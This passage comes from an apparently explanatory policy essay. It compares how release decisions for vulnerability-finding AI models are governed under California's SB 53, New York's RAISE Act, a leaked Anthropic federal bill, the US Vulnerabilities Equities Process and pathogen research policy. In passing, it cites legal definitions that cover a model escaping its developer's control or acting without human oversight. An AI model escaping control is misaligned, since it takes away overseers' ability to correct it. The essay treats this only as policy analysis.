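Nationality is also a poor way to separate attackers from defenders. A ban on foreign users stops a French hospital from using a model to check its software, but doesn't stop an American criminal from using the model to attack that software. The ban makes more sense if the government cares mainly about foreign spies, or gives little weight to harm prevented abroad. Other governments weigh that harm differently. The trade news site PPC Land reported that on June 1 the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on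 EU access to Mythos, which needed American permission.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must notify the state of serious safety incidents, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation of the law.

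The law makes a company's own risk limit enforceable for as long as the company keeps it, but it doesn't bar any release for being too dangerous. A developer that published a limit of 1 in 5,000 and then released a model whose risk it had estimated at 1 in 1,000 could be fined. It could instead change the limit before the release, as long as it published the new framework with a justification within 30 days. A fine of $1 million is small next to the $1.7 billion that general release would earn the laboratory in the earlier example, though the loss of trust from a public violation could hurt it far more than the fine.

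California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The blackout in the running example is large enough to meet this threshold, but $6 billion of ordinary damage spread over thousands of crimes would not count, because the threshold applies to each incident separately. Anterola and colleagues' $1 billion reference level is much stricter because it applies to the total harm expected in a year.

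The definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, provides expert help with certain weapons, or escapes its developer's or user's control. An attack that criminals plan and direct with a model's help might therefore not count, however much damage it caused. The definition leaves out much of the offensive uplift from a model that finds vulnerabilities.

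The law also sets its own baseline. A developer can disregard the danger from information that is publicly available in much the same form, unless the source is another foundation model. For example, it can disregard an exploit method found in a textbook, but not one that people can get only from a rival's chatbot. This prevents developers from using each other's releases to make their own look harmless, at least where the danger comes from information.

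New York came closer to limiting releases. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it. The final version dropped the ban and closely follows California's disclosure rules. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

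The abandoned wording could have let a court weigh a model's defensive benefits against its risks. American courts often judge whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing it with the burden of avoiding it. For a vulnerability-finding model, that burden includes the attacks defenders would fail to stop without it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill with similar language, in 2024. As a result, neither state has a rule for deciding how much defensive benefit would justify a dangerous release.

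Congress may override parts of these laws. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would set up a federal framework and temporarily displace certain state AI laws.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

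The bill's requirement that harm be "imminent" matters more than its dollar threshold. A $1 trillion blackout would cause a thousand times the damage the bill requires, but a 0.1 percent chance of one in the next year is hard to call imminent. Under netting, withholding beats general release once that chance exceeds 0.6 percent, because the expected loss from catastrophe is then greater than the $6 billion of other net benefits. If a court required at least a 10 percent chance, the government could not act when the chance was between 0.6 and 10 percent, even though netting would favor withholding.

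A limit on imminent danger suits threats that are visible as they develop, such as a stolen model that someone is already using against a power company. It works badly for open weights, because an attack may become imminent only after thousands of people have downloaded them.

The reported conditions don't mention benefits. A judge might still consider benefits, because courts often look at the public interest before ordering a company to stop something. Defenders who relied on the model could then argue against the order, but only after the government had shown that a catastrophe was imminent. Few benefits would outweigh an imminent catastrophe, so in practice the bill sets a very permissive limit.

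Outside evaluators would check the models and tell the Commerce Department about any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that laboratories could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Stanciuc reports complaints that the bill doesn't require evaluators to be licensed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

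Safety advocates prefer the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July, partly because it would make a model easier to block. Anthropic has agreed to reword the part of its bill that would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. The company described its proposals as sensible policies that Congress should adopt.

### Whether to disclose a software flaw

When an American agency discovers a software flaw that nobody else seems to know about, it can tell the software's maker, who can then fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. Agencies choose between these options through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where an "equity" is an agency's interest in the outcome. The charter published in November 2017 lists four groups of considerations.

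| Interest | What the agencies consider |
|---|---|
| Defense | How many people use the product, whether others will probably find and exploit the flaw, how much harm they could do, and whether enough users would install a patch |
| Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations | How useful the flaw is, whether another method would work, and whether disclosure would expose sources or methods |
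| Business | How industry would react if it learned that the government had known |
| Foreign relations | How other countries would react |

The charter favors disclosing a flaw unless the government has a clear and overriding interest in using it. This is a compensatory rule that gives defense more weight than offense. A valuable enough intelligence operation can justify leaving the public exposed, and no level of danger automatically requires disclosure.

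Representatives of about ten agencies try to reach a consensus on whether to disclose a flaw. If they can't, they take a majority vote, and an agency that objects to the result can appeal to the National Security Council. The vote doesn't measure how much each agency has at stake. Suppose that disclosing a flaw would prevent $200 million of harm to companies that two agencies represent, while keeping it secret is worth $5 million to each of the other eight. The agencies would vote eight to two to keep it secret, although disclosure is better by $160 million. An appeal can correct this, but only if the losing agencies pursue it.

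Before disclosing a flaw, the agencies ask whether enough people would install the fix to outweigh what attackers learn from the disclosure. A company could apply the same test to early access when it decides whether to release a model. It would count a repaired flaw as a benefit only to the extent that users installed the repair, and would subtract the damage to those who hadn't.

However, "offense" means different things in the two decisions. In the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, it is the government's own hacking, which is a benefit of keeping a flaw secret, whereas in a release decision it is mostly other people's crime and espionage, which is a cost of release. The process shows that officials can weigh security against a competing interest case by case, but because of this difference, the relative weights it uses don't carry over to AI models.

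Keeping a flaw secret can also fail. The NSA used a flaw in Windows for years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many users hadn't installed it, and the WannaCry worm spread through their machines in May. A developer that withholds a model runs a similar risk, because someone may steal the weights before defenders have had a chance to prepare.

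Scale is another difference. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, according to its unclassified count. Mozilla fixed 271 in one browser during its early access to Mythos Preview. A board that debates each flaw separately can't keep up with a model that finds thousands. A release decision has to cover all of them at once, including those nobody has found yet.

The June executive order brings the two decisions together. During its early access to a company's new model, the government may use the model to find unknown flaws, which agencies would normally have to submit to this process. The NSA, the process's secretariat, could want to keep some of them secret. If it did so, part of the model's ability to find flaws would be used for espionage in the weeks before other defenders could use the model.

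### Research on dangerous pathogens

Scientists sometimes make a virus more dangerous to learn how a pandemic might start or to prepare a vaccine. In 2017, the US health department introduced a review for funding such work on potential pandemic pathogens. Reviewers had to find that the benefits to society justified the risks, but this was only one of eight criteria. Others were that the laboratory could do the work safely, that the research was ethically justifiable, and that no safer method could answer the same question equally well.

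This approach combines weighing with separate thresholds. A large benefit could justify a larger risk, but it couldn't make up for an unsafe laboratory. Even a project whose benefits exceeded its risks could fail if a safer experiment would have achieved the same thing.

The condition about alternatives would be useful for AI releases, since Anthropic's current policy doesn't include one. Under such a condition, a developer would have to show that no safer plan worked as well. It couldn't justify immediate general release if giving defenders access six months earlier would make the general release safer and score higher overall.

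The policy has since changed twice. In May 2024, the White House science office issued a broader policy that kept the assessment of risks and benefits. On May 5, 2025, the day before that policy took effect, Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. That term covers work that could have serious consequences for society by making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. The order gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and the deadline passed that September without a replacement.

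During the suspension, a promising vaccine can't justify federal funding for a covered project, so the rule works like a limit. American pathogen policy thus moved from weighing benefits to a temporary ban, the reverse of Anthropic's move from a limit to weighing. Both choices of rule depended on more than the evidence about a particular project or model.

Pathogen research is an imperfect comparison for AI. Most of the danger in a pathogen experiment comes from an accident, a theft or the misuse of published results, and the laboratory can contain the virus. A model release, however, deliberately gives outsiders access to the model. The government also controls pathogen research mainly through funding, which gives it little control over AI companies that raise their own money.

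Delay also matters more for a model that finds security flaws, because withholding it can affect next month's attacks, whereas postponing an experiment usually makes little difference to next month's outbreaks. A suspension like the one in 2025 would therefore need a stronger justification if it applied to such a model, unless selected defenders could keep using the model in the meantime.
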